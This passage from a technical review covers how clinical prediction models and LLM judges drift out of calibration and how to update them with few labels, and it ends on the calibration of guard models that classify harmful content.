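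Davis looked for causes by comparing the drift with other changes in the records. Overprediction grew as event rates fell. The kidney models' calibration diverged when the links between predictors and outcome changed, and the random forest and neural network drifted less than the regressions. In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) built a second set of models on 2006 admissions to predict death within 30 days of admission, and tested them on the following seven years. Changes in patient mix mattered more here, and they harmed calibration less in the random forest, the neural network and a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

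### The ladder of updates

Medical statisticians order corrections by how many parameters they re-estimate. The first changes only the intercept, the second changes the intercept and slope (Platt scaling on log-odds), and the third refits every coefficient.

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, propose a way of choosing the lowest rung that is good enough. It compares each simpler model with the full refit, using twice the difference in log-likelihood on the new patients. For a model with p coefficients besides the intercept, the steps are:

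1. Test the refit against the original model, with p + 1 degrees of freedom. If the refit is not significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, test the refit against the original with a new intercept, with p degrees of freedom. If it is not significantly better, use the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, test the refit against the original with a new intercept and slope, with p − 1 degrees of freedom. If it is not significantly better, use those two numbers, and if it is, use the refit.

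When the original model is still correct, the first test rejects it about 5% of the time, and the later tests cannot add false alarms because they run only after a rejection. In simulations, the actual rate was between 5% and 8% and was highest in the smallest samples.

Vergouwe and colleagues tried the procedure on three models applied to new patients. The fourth row below shows the shift that the odds correction for label shift would have given, calculated from the two base rates.

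| | Slow-growing prostate cancer | Death after brain injury | Serious infection in feverish children |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients (positives) | 278 (136) | 822 (281) | 2,019 (223) |
| Base rate, old and new | 20%, 49% | 24%, 34% | 13%, 11% |
| Intercept shift needed | 2.58 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| Shift implied by the base rates | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Slope on new patients | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.96 |
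| Update selected | intercept | full refit | full refit |

The odds correction would have been about right only for the children. For prostate cancer, it would have made half of the necessary adjustment. For brain injury, it would have added an error, because the predictors already accounted for the new patients' higher risk. One can estimate the intercept directly from a handful of outcomes in the new population, without deciding which kind of shift has occurred.

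In the prostate example, the refitted model improved on the original by a chi-square of 326, but on the model with only a new intercept by just 7.3, so updating the intercept alone achieved 98% of the improvement. The refitted model was also overconfident, with a calibration slope of 0.86 after correction for overfitting, and 0.76 when it was fitted to only the first 100 patients.

The two refits that the procedure did select are less convincing. They raised AUROC by 0.01, and after correction for overfitting they explained no more of the variation in outcomes than the original models. With hundreds of events, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

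The procedure can also err the other way, by missing a real problem. Suppose a model has 15 parameters to refit, but only the intercept is wrong, and correcting it improves the chi-square by 10. A test of the intercept alone would easily detect this (p = 0.002). But the first step of the procedure requires a total improvement of 25, so refitting the other 14 parameters would have to add 15 by chance, which happens less than 40% of the time.

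*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to models without a likelihood, such as random forests. In simulations, the test selected an intercept change when the outcome rate had changed, little or no updating when only the patient mix had changed, and a refit when the links between predictors and outcome had changed. On real veterans' data with small update sets, it selected simpler updates than later performance justified. Refitting a judge model would mean retraining it, so a team with 50 labels is choosing between no change, a new intercept, and a new intercept and slope.

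Like any calibration map, an update needs to be checked on new cases. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that fitting an update removes, on the fitting data, exactly the kinds of misfit that the update has parameters for.

### Updating again and again

Testing a single update does not show how often a model should be updated. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) used records of US lung transplants from 2010 to 2015 to simulate repeated updates to a model that predicts death within a year of the operation. The starting model came from 2,853 earlier patients, of whom 17.8% had died, compared with 13.2% of the 10,948 patients in the 2010 to 2015 records. Each quarter supplied about 456 patients and 60 deaths. They tested each updated model on the next patients to arrive, for whom the ideal calibration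 slope is 1.

| Strategy | Brier score, quarterly updates | Slope, quarterly updates | Brier score, updates every two years | Slope, updates every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.114 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.114 | 0.80 |
| Vergouwe's procedure | 0.116 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.58 |
| Full refit | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.114 | 0.57 |

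Refitting 15 parameters on 60 deaths was no better than leaving the model unchanged, and the resulting probabilities were almost unrelated to the outcomes. Vergouwe's procedure made no change in 12 of the 24 quarters but chose a full refit in five, which probably explains its poor calibration slope. Changing only the intercept gave the best or joint-best Brier score, and waiting two years between changes worsened the score by only 0.001.

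The differences look small partly because this model ranks patients poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60. Predicting the overall rate of 13.2% for every patient would have scored 0.115, which is better than the model without updates and only slightly worse than the best updated versions. The replay also makes every strategy look better than it would in practice. It updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but in a working hospital the one-year outcomes would have arrived a year too late for that.

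*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found slightly worse calibration with updates than without in a simulation where the event rate stayed constant. When the event rate drifted, the calibration intercept of the model without updates moved steadily away from zero, while its calibration slope stayed within 0.02 of 1.

How many old labels to keep depends on the speed of the drift. If the correct intercept moves by d a year and one year's labels estimate it with variance v, then averaging over the last k years gives a squared error of about

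(dk/2)² + v/k,

which is smallest when k³ = 2v/d². Suppose a team labels 50 transcripts a year from a group in which 40% are positive, so that v is about 0.083. At the kidney models' rate of drift, 0.026 a year, the best window is about six years. At EuroSCORE's rate, 0.072, it is about three. Developers of a self-updating model for COVID-19 patients, described in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, faced the same trade-off between recency and sample size and settled on the latest 2,000 patients.

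### Letting a detector decide

A team can update a model when its calibration visibly worsens instead of on a fixed schedule. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector for this. The detector adjusts a running calibration curve slightly after each new outcome, much as online Platt scaling does. It also keeps a window of recent calibration errors, which grows while the errors are stable. When the newer errors are clearly larger than the older ones, the detector raises an alarm and returns the recent cases as a possible calibration set for the update. In simulations, most of those cases came from after the drift had begun.

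*Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model* (Davis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that this saves work. Its model predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart. Veterans' hospitals use such predictions to compare their results. The test covered 90,295 procedures between 2013 and 2019.

| Strategy | Updates | Observed injuries divided by predicted |
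|---|---|---|
| No update | none | 0.75 |
| Retraining every year | 5 retrainings | 0.94 |
| Updating when monitoring calls for it | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 1.01 |

Three well-timed updates worked better than five scheduled ones, perhaps because yearly retraining on older data lagged behind a falling rate. This result comes from one model over one period, and the ratio reflects only the average prediction. Still, updating had a large practical effect. Without updates, most of the 18 regions appeared to have fewer injuries than expected. With either kind of update, 16 regions were as expected and two were getting worse.

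A detector needs about 2,200 patients, or 170 expected events, to have an 80% chance of noticing that a 7.7% rate has fallen by a fifth, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues quote a similar rule of thumb, that checking a model takes at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer class. At the 2% rate of the running example, the same test would take about 9,000 randomly chosen, labeled transcripts.

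### Moving a model to a new site

A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere has the same problem with less data. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) covers one urban and two rural hospitals in Tennessee that already used LACE+, a published score for the risk of death or unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. A statistical guideline recommended about 15,000 to 16,500 cases to recalibrate the score at each rural hospital, but one averaged 3,187 cases a year and the other 905.

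Platt scaling on those local cases brought calibration closer to the ideal than the urban hospital's map did, but the results varied more from year to year. Pooling cases from all three hospitals hardly helped, because the urban hospital supplied 88 to 97% of them and the pooled map was nearly the same as that hospital's own.

The guideline may be too strict for this purpose. It was designed for measuring a model's performance precisely, which takes more labels than fitting two numbers, as an earlier section explained. Brown and colleagues also used intensive-care records to simulate a hospital network, in which four groups of smaller hospitals had about 1,150 to 3,250 cases each, too few to meet the guideline. The table shows how far the intercept and slope were from their ideal values of 0 and 1, so lower is better.

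| Group | Main hospital's map | Pooled map | Local map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast 1 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Northeast 2 | 1.07 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Northeast 3 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| South 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Local fitting worked better in three of the four groups. In the fourth, the main hospital's map already suited the new patients. Brown and colleagues also tried enlarging the local sets by duplicating cases, which adds no information and gave slightly worse results in all four groups. Using synthetic patients, from generators trained on all the hospitals' data, did not improve on the better of the pooled and local maps in any group.

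An even smaller sample can be enough for correcting the intercept. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tested a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy on 100 new patients, 25 of whom developed it. The intercept was off by −1.04, more than four times its standard error, while the slope was 1.13. The sample was too small to establish that the model still ranked patients as well as before, since the interval for AUROC ran from 0.58 to 0.83. The Brier score did not reveal the intercept error. It improved slightly, from 0.215 to 0.207, but only because the condition was rarer among the new patients, and a constant prediction of 25% would have scored better, at 0.188.

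*Against reflexive recalibration* objects to making such corrections without first asking why a model is miscalibrated. It also points out that nobody has defined "local". Patients in London may differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris. A team with several kinds of agent task must likewise decide which tasks should share a calibration map.

### What hospital records cannot show

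Doctors act on predictions, and this changes the outcomes. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk without treatment, and a calibrated model predicts 40%. Doctors treat everyone above 25%, and the treatment prevents half of the events, so 200 occur instead of 400. A model refitted to these records predicts a 20% risk. The doctors then stop treating such patients, and the number of events returns to 400. In an intensive-care simulation reported by HealthDay, retraining a mortality model once on records altered by its own use reduced its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly identified, by 9 to 39%. A monitor that blocks an agent's suspicious actions would similarly distort the data later used to calibrate it.

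The causes of drift are also hard to separate. While kidney injuries became rarer in the veterans' hospitals, patients grew older, more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer, and doctors prescribed various drugs more often. With one health system and nine yearly measurements that mostly trend in one direction, almost any two changes will be correlated. Davis's explanations are plausible, but the simulations are better evidence about which update suits which cause, because the researchers chose the shift.

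AI evaluations differ from hospital predictions mainly in where the labels come from. A hospital usually learns whether a patient died, whatever the model predicted. Most agent transcripts have no such later outcome, so a person has to read each one and judge it, and that judgment becomes the label. A drift detector can't work until people supply these labels. Developers can also replace the agent or the judge overnight, so the drift of a few hundredths in log-odds a year seen in hospitals doesn't indicate how long a judge's calibration map will last.

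## Tests on language models used as judges

Developers often use one judge for many kinds of task, so a calibration map fitted on answers to maths problems may end up correcting scores for code or summaries. Afrin and Shihab proved that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from it, as described in an earlier section. They also measured how often transferred maps do harm in practice.

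### Moving a map from one task to another

Two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, each answered 40 questions in eight domains: school maths, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes/no question, summaries, code, and questions that invite common misconceptions. Thirteen judges read each question with a reference answer and the model's answer, then wrote a number between 0 and 1 for how correct that answer was. Eight of the judges had one to seven billion parameters, four had seven to nine billion, and one was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic.

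Each of the eight domains can be the source for the other seven, which gives 56 transfers per judge. The eight small judges scored both models' answers (448 transfers per model), and the other five scored only Qwen's (280), for a total of 1,176. In each transfer, Afrin and Shihab fitted a map on 24 labelled source answers and tested it on 24 target answers. They fitted separate maps on the other 16 target answers, a labelled sample small enough for a team to collect in practice.

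The table shows the results for the small judges on Qwen's answers. Harm means a worse Brier score than the raw scores had in the same transfer.

| Method | Labels used | Average Brier score | Transfers with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | none | 0.414 | |
| Temperature scaling | 24 source | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 24 source | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 source | 0.336 | 33% |
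| Temperature scaling, pooled | 168 from seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target | 0.243 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 target | 0.278 | 12% |

The harm rates are imprecise because the same judges and domains recur in many transfers. The 95% intervals are 18 to 48% for source-fitted Platt scaling and 0 to 24% for temperature scaling on target labels. The methods ranked in much the same order on Llama's answers, where the harm rates were 24% for source-fitted Platt scaling, 8% for source-fitted temperature scaling and 5% for temperature scaling on target labels.

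Assigning every answer a probability of 0.5 would give a Brier score of exactly 0.25. The raw scores do far worse, and the best method does barely better. These judges ranked answers poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.61, and were often confident when wrong. A high temperature pulls all their scores towards 0.5, which probably accounts for most of the improvement. It also explains why temperature scaling transfers safely, since probabilities near 0.5 can't be badly wrong unless one class is much more common than the other in the target data.

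Platt scaling's intercept carries the source's base rate into the target. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope was almost zero, so the map assigned every answer a probability close to the source's share of correct answers. If 10% of source answers are correct and 70% of target answers are, a constant prediction of 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.57 on the target.

We therefore shouldn't expect the success of temperature scaling to carry over to rare behaviour. In the running example, assigning every transcript a probability of 0.5 would raise the Brier score from 0.032 to 0.25.

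### Why Platt scaling hurt the stronger judges

Source-fitted Platt scaling improved the small judges' scores on average but worsened those of the larger ones. For the judges with seven to nine billion parameters, it made scores worse in 55% of transfers. The next table gives average Brier scores.

| Judges | Raw | Platt, 24 source labels | Platt, 16 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small judges | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.278 |
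| Four judges of 7–9 billion parameters | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

The transferred map left the stronger judges with lower errors than the small ones. It counts as harmful for them only because their raw scores were already better, so the error from a wrong base rate outweighed the gain from reducing overconfidence. The image classifiers in an earlier section showed a similar effect. The bottom row covers only one judge, and Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive. Still, 16 target labels helped all three groups and did no harm in any transfer for Sonnet.

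### Why the standard corrections failed

Importance weighting did not change the average for Platt scaling, which was 0.362 with and without the weights. As an earlier section described, the source and target texts barely overlapped and the capped weights were almost equal, so the weighted fit was almost the same as the ordinary one. The classifier used to compute the weights compared only the words in the questions, so a different representation of the cases might have revealed some overlap.

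To rule out a programming error, Afrin and Shihab built artificial shifts from the judges' real scores. In one, the chance of a correct answer was 0.75 for scores below the median and 0.25 above it. Scores were mostly high in the source and mostly low in the target. They had restricted Platt scaling to slopes of zero or more, so it couldn't fit a probability that falls as the score rises, and weighting had to help. The table gives average Brier scores in the target.

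| Artificial shift | Platt scaling | Estimated correction | Correction with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, wrong curve shape | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Covariate shift, mild | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The weighting code worked when source and target overlapped. Under the mild covariate shift, no correction was needed because one logistic curve fit both populations.

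The estimated correction for label shift was EM, which infers the new base rate from unlabelled scores. It helped in the artificial test, but on the real transfers it worsened the average Brier score by 0.023 and did harm 49% of the time. On Llama's answers it did harm 59% of the time. EM assumes that correct answers score alike in every domain, so it attributes any difference in scores to a difference in accuracy. This gives the wrong base rate if a judge scores code lower than yes/no answers of the same quality. EM also had only 16 target scores and started from a source map that was often poor. The same problem appeared with larger samples in Öhman and Koufakou's emotion classifiers, described earlier.

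### The accuracy gap and the certificate of failure

The accuracy gap, the difference between the shares of correct answers in source and target, was a weak predictor of the change in Brier score after Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25 on Qwen's answers, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and 0.09 on Llama's. Measuring the gap and the outcome on overlapping labels would have inflated the correlation for Qwen to 0.44. For both sets of answers, the raw scores' Brier score on the 16 target labels was a better predictor of the error after calibration.

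Afrin and Shihab also turned the gap into a formal test, which they call a certificate, that can prove a transferred map has failed. With high probability, the map's calibration error in the target is at least

observed accuracy gap − change in the average stated probability − difference between accuracy and average stated probability in the source − 4ε_s − 2ε_t,

where the differences are absolute values and ε_s and ε_t allow for sampling error in source and target. For K candidate maps, n labels in a domain and a failure chance of δ,

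ε = √( ln(4(K + 1)/δ) / (2n) ).

With six maps, δ = 0.05 and 16 labels in each domain, ε is 0.44. The test then subtracts 6ε, or 2.7, from a gap that can never exceed 1, so it cannot reject any map. With 1,024 labels in each domain it still subtracts 0.33, so the observed gap must be at least 0.43 to prove a calibration error above 0.10, even if the other terms are zero. On synthetic populations with known answers, the test rejected none of the maps with errors above 0.10 when it had up to 256 labels per domain, 2% of them with 512 and 13% with 1,024. It never rejected a good map, which reflects how conservative it is.

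Much of this weakness is avoidable. The certificate builds on the simpler lower bound from an earlier section, which is the difference between the average stated probability and the share of positives in the target. A team with target labels can measure that difference directly, without the source. With 1,024 labels and six maps, the same kind of worst-case inequality gives a margin of about 0.10. An ordinary 95% interval for one map has a similar margin with about 100 labels. Even so, Afrin and Shihab seem right to advise a team with 16 labels to use them to fit a map.

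### Better probabilities, worse decisions

In a separate test, a system accepted an answer if its estimated probability of being correct was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, with a penalty of 0.5. For each domain, Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on the other seven domains. The scaling moved many scores below the threshold, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

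If accepting a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, the right threshold is 0.5, and probabilities calibrated on the target would give an average loss of at most 0.5, the same as abstaining every time. The maps were therefore badly off near the threshold in the new domain, regardless of their effect on the average penalty. But the size of the increase is hard to interpret. With a loss of 1 per wrong answer, accepting 37% of answers could give an average loss of at most 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.685, so the paper must count errors in some other way. Temperature scaling would have changed none of these decisions, since no temperature can move a score across 0.5.

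### How far the audit can be trusted

Each domain has only 40 questions and each transfer only 24 test answers, so any single result is mostly noise and only the averages are informative. The broad pattern was fairly stable across ten splits of the questions, with temperature scaling on target labels always best or tied for best.

The shortened text given to the judges and the way their confidence was collected are a bigger worry. The prompt cut each answer to 300 characters and each reference to 200, which may have removed the final line of a maths solution or half of a program. Confidence scores came from the judges' written output, and one judge, Gemma-2, produced no usable number for 21% of answers, which were then scored 0.5. When the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning, the overall failure rate ranged from 2% to 11%, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

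Some labels are also doubtful. A small Qwen model decided 65% of the labels for summaries, and a fixed rule based on word overlap agreed with only a third of the labels in that domain. Both answer generators were very small, so the audit provides little evidence of how judges score the output of current models.

### Combining several judges

A team can use several judges on each case, but it then needs labelled cases to learn how to combine their verdicts. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared two ways of combining them, using seven judges. The first is a full table, which gives every pattern of verdicts its own probability, estimated from the labelled cases with that pattern. The second is a simple combination, such as an average or a weighted sum, which turns the verdicts into one number and calibrates that number.

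The table can capture any interaction between judges, such as two that are reliable only when they disagree. But seven judges that each answer "A", "B" or "tie" can produce 3⁷ = 2,187 patterns, and most will not appear in a small calibration set. By the formula used earlier, fitting k numbers to n labels adds at most about k/(4n) to the Brier score. If the judges answer only "A" or "B", the table has 128 numbers to fit and a weighted sum has eight. With 800 labels, fitting adds at most about 0.04 to the Brier score for the table and 0.0025 for the sum.

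Zhu and colleagues used four benchmarks. RewardBench and LLMBar contain pairs of responses, one known to be better than the other. Arena100K contains people's preferences between chatbot answers, and SummEval contains human ratings of summaries. Each benchmark was tested with several numbers of fitting labels, which gave 20 settings in total. Simple combinations had the lower average error in 16 of them, and in 11 of those 16 the interval excluded zero. The table shows the errors at the largest number of labels. They are Brier scores except for SummEval, where they are squared errors on ratings rescaled from 0 to 1.

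| Benchmark | Best single judge | Full table, all seven judges | Full table, selected judges | Simple combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| LLMBar | 0.219 | 0.211 | 0.203 | 0.186 |
| SummEval | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| Arena100K | 0.234 | 0.245 | 0.233 | 0.232 |

On SummEval and Arena100K, the full table of seven judges did worse than one well-chosen judge, and the simple combination barely improved on that judge. Panels helped more on the other two benchmarks. Adding terms for pairs of judges never improved the weighted sums, so there was apparently little interaction between judges to learn.

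The table performed best when Zhu and colleagues created artificial data in which the label depended on six judges jointly and no judge's verdict was informative alone. With 16 labels, 77% of new cases had a pattern of verdicts absent from the calibration set. By 512 labels every pattern had appeared, and the table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as labels were added. Real judges might interact in this way on some tasks, but a team would need hundreds of labels to find out.

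With only 50 labels, even a weighted sum of seven judges' verdicts could worsen the Brier score by up to 0.04. Averaging the verdicts with equal weights and then applying Platt scaling requires fitting only two numbers, so it is the safer choice for the team in the running example.

### Weak judges and the price of a panel

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, examines whether a team should discard its less accurate judges. In theory it should keep them, because if each judge's reliability were known, adding a judge could never worsen the best possible log loss. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, since its verdicts can be reversed.

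Reliability has to be estimated, though, and the estimation errors add up over a large panel. The natural weight for a judge with accuracy a is ln(a/(1 − a)), which is zero for a judge that guesses. With 50 labels, the estimated weight of such a judge has a standard error of 0.28. The votes of 100 independent guessing judges would add random log-odds with a standard deviation of 2.8, enough to turn a probability of 0.5 into 0.94 or 0.06. Adding up the votes of judges that make the same mistakes also counts one piece of evidence many times.

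Li's panels had between 38 and 174 judges. The method weighted each judge's vote by its accuracy on the labelled cases, added up the votes and applied beta calibration with a penalty. On all four benchmarks, the full panel had a lower log loss than the five most accurate judges. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the log loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the five judges.

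The two papers' label budgets are easy to misread. Zhu and colleagues vary only the number of labels used to fit the combination, but they also use labels to order the judges and choose the final method. Li's main results use half of each benchmark for all fitting.

| Benchmark | Zhu and colleagues: fitting | Zhu and colleagues: ordering and choosing | Zhu and colleagues: total | Li: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
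| RewardBench | 50–800 | 600 | 650–1,400 | about 1,490 |
| LLMBar | 20–300 | 200 | 220–500 | about 210 |
| SummEval | 32–800 | 384 | 416–1,184 | |
| Arena100K | 50–400 | 400 | 450–800 | |
| JudgeBench | | | | 175 |
| RewardBench 2 | | | | about 930 |

A result that Zhu and colleagues list as using 50 labels on RewardBench therefore used 650. Their pairwise benchmarks also include every comparison twice, with the responses in both orders, so the number of separate human judgements is about half the number of labels. Li reports that the full panel needs only about 30 labels on some benchmarks.

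### Do log losses of 0.006 reflect the judges?

A log loss of 0.006 is suspiciously low. Each case with a stated probability on the wrong side of 0.5 adds at least ln 2 = 0.69 to the total, so an average of 0.006 allows errors on fewer than 1% of cases. Before calibration, Li's full panel was right on 93.6% of RewardBench pairs and 73.9% of JudgeBench pairs. Beta calibration raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%. Rescaling one vote share per case could do that only if the correct answer was the same letter in every case, or if the votes already separated the "A" cases from the "B" cases perfectly.

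This is probably because the correct answer always had the label 1. Li records each judge's verdict as correct or incorrect, which makes "correct" the natural label for every case. A map can then reach a very low loss by giving every case a probability close to 1, regardless of the judges' verdicts.

Other figures fit this explanation. Li limits probabilities to at most 0.999, so the lowest possible log loss is −ln 0.999 = 0.001. Isotonic regression and a more flexible way of combining the judges both reached 0.001 on held-out cases from all four benchmarks. Memorising the calibration set, Li's reason for dismissing these results, can't make predictions on new cases nearly perfect. When Li replaced the true labels with random ones, the log loss rose to about 0.7, as it should when both labels occur.

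Zhu and colleagues provide a rough outside check because they showed each pair in both orders, which makes the two labels equally common. Their best Brier score on RewardBench was about 0.022. Log loss is never lower than the Brier score, so their log loss must have been at least 0.022, which is nearly four times Li's figure. They used fewer judges, and different ones, which could explain part of the gap.

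If this reading is right, a constant prediction of 0.999 would beat Li's recommended method, and the comparison between full and reduced panels shows only how quickly each fit's predictions approach 1. The threshold of 30 labels has the same problem. Such a map also could not be applied to new cases, because nobody can record a verdict as correct before knowing the answer.

Some of Li's results still hold, because neither the weighted vote nor temperature scaling has an intercept. Both methods therefore treat the two answers symmetrically, and swapping the labels along with the verdicts leaves their log loss unchanged. Discarding weak judges seems to have helped on two benchmarks. On JudgeBench, the full panel had a log loss of 0.545 after temperature scaling, while the three most accurate judges had 0.501 with no calibration. On RewardBench, the figures were 0.229 and 0.200. The result on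 RewardBench 2 is unclear, because Li gives two figures for the full panel after temperature scaling, 0.52 and 0.36, compared with 0.52 for the top three.

The theoretical case for keeping weak judges still stands, but these experiments don't show that it holds with a few dozen labels. A fair test would put the responses in random order, record whether each judge preferred the first one, and label the cases the same way. Readers can also compare a paper's log loss with that of the best constant prediction, which would have exposed the problem here.

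### Reading confidence from a judge's activations

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the judges' internal activations rather than using their stated confidence. After the judge has written its reasoning and verdict, the probe takes the activations at the last token, usually from a middle layer, and uses a weighted sum of them to estimate the probability that the verdict is right. Training minimises the Brier score on verdicts already marked right or wrong.

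The probes need many labels, since they have a weight for every activation in the layer. The training and test data came from about 23,000 labelled pairs of responses. The table compares the probes' ECE with that of the judges' stated confidence on held-out pairs with objectively correct answers and on two benchmarks not used in training. The last column shows how well the probe separated right verdicts from wrong ones on JudgeBench.

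| Judge | Held-out pairs: spoken, probe | JudgeBench: spoken, probe | RewardBench: spoken, probe | Probe AUROC, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.174, 0.075 | 0.188, 0.119 | 0.038, 0.145 | 0.52 |
| Llama 70B | 0.131, 0.025 | 0.145, 0.077 | 0.045, 0.067 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108, 0.028 | 0.107, 0.059 | 0.027, 0.106 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.152, 0.119 | 0.127, 0.126 | 0.019, 0.192 | 0.62 |

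The probes were better calibrated on the held-out pairs and usually on JudgeBench, but worse on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that judges are right more often on RewardBench, so their usual high confidence better matches their accuracy, while the probes are underconfident. They suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage where mistakes have serious consequences. It is still miscalibration, though, and it looks like the familiar error of applying an old base rate to a new population. Fitting a new intercept on a few dozen RewardBench labels might remove most of it, but they didn't try this.

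The comparison also favours the probes because they learned from thousands of labels, while the spoken confidence received no calibration. Platt scaling on spoken confidence, fitted to the same labels, would show how much of the gain comes from the activations and how much from knowing how often the judge is right. The AUROC figures suggest that a large part comes from knowing how often the judge is right. For Llama 8B, the probe hardly distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones on JudgeBench, so its lower ECE comes almost entirely from an average confidence closer to the judge's accuracy.

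A probe needs only one run of the judge, while repeated sampling asks the judge the same question ten times and counts its answers. On the held-out pairs, probes were also better calibrated for most judges. But they require access to the judge's activations, and a team may have to train a new probe whenever the judge changes. A team with 50 labels can't train one from scratch, but it could fit a calibration map to the scores from a probe trained on someone else's data.

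### Ratings on a scale

Many judges give ratings from 1 to 5, and the aim is then often to match human ratings on the same scale. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, propose quantile matching, a method from educational testing. It replaces a judge's rating with the human rating at the same percentile:

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)),

where F_J(j) is the share of the judge's ratings at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ finds the human rating that the same share of human ratings fall at or below.

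Suppose a lenient judge gives 10% of answers a 3, 30% a 4 and 60% a 5, while people give 10% a 2, 30% a 3, 40% a 4 and 20% a 5. The correction changes the judge's 3s to 2s and its 4s to 3s. Its 5s stay 5s, because 100% of both the judge's and people's ratings are at or below 5. As a result, 60% of answers still have the top rating, compared with 20% from people.

Subasic and colleagues compared 17 maps, including a variant of their own, on five datasets and four judge models, among them GPT-5 and Kimi K3. The table gives median results for two of the maps. The distance between distributions measures how far the corrected ratings would have to move along the scale to match the overall distribution of human ratings.

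| Map | Average error, in rating points | Distance between distributions | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

Isotonic regression made the distribution of ratings worse than it was without calibration. The method replaces each judge rating with an average of the corresponding human ratings, and these averages cluster near the middle of the scale. Calibration did not change the judges' ranking of answers, and the median rank correlation with people was 0.49 before and after.

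Matching a distribution is a different goal from calibration. Quantile matching ignores which judge rating and which human rating belong to the same answer. After correction, a judge that rated at random could therefore match the human distribution closely and still be useless for any single answer. Isotonic regression with enough labels would correctly give all of that judge's answers about the same average rating. Quantile matching suits a team that wants a realistic overall spread of ratings. A team that has to act on single cases needs the probability that a person would give, say, a 4 or a 5. It can estimate this by labelling each case by whether the human rating is at least 4, then applying Platt scaling to the judge's rating.

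The maps needed only a modest number of labels. Stopping after 200 labels left a typical map 5 to 6% worse than its best result, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% worse. Fixed limits like these worked better than five rules for detecting when a map had stopped improving.

On the BiGGen Bench dataset, no map came close to the average error reached on other datasets, however many labels it had. BiGGen Bench's grading instructions differ from item to item, so a 4 from the judge may correspond to a human 2 under one set of instructions and a human 5 under another. A single map averages over these cases. Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate map for each task or rating criterion, which multiplies the labelling work. Li and Yang's method, described earlier, shares the shape of the map across questions and fits a constant for each. It might reduce that work, but it would still need some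 labels for every set of instructions.

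## Tests on classifiers for harmful and misaligned behaviour

The judges in the last section mostly graded answer quality. Safety evaluations more often classify a prompt, response or transcript as harmful or not, and many use a guard model, a language model trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The guard's probability comes from the scores it gives those two words as its next output, rescaled to add up to 1.

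### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 benchmarks. Six classify both users' prompts and models' responses, and three classify only responses. ECE here measures the gap between a guard's confidence in its verdict and how often the verdict is right. The guards' average ECE across the benchmarks ranged from 0.144 (WildGuard) to 0.285 (the first Llama Guard) for prompts, and from 0.114 (MD-Judge) to 0.280 for responses.

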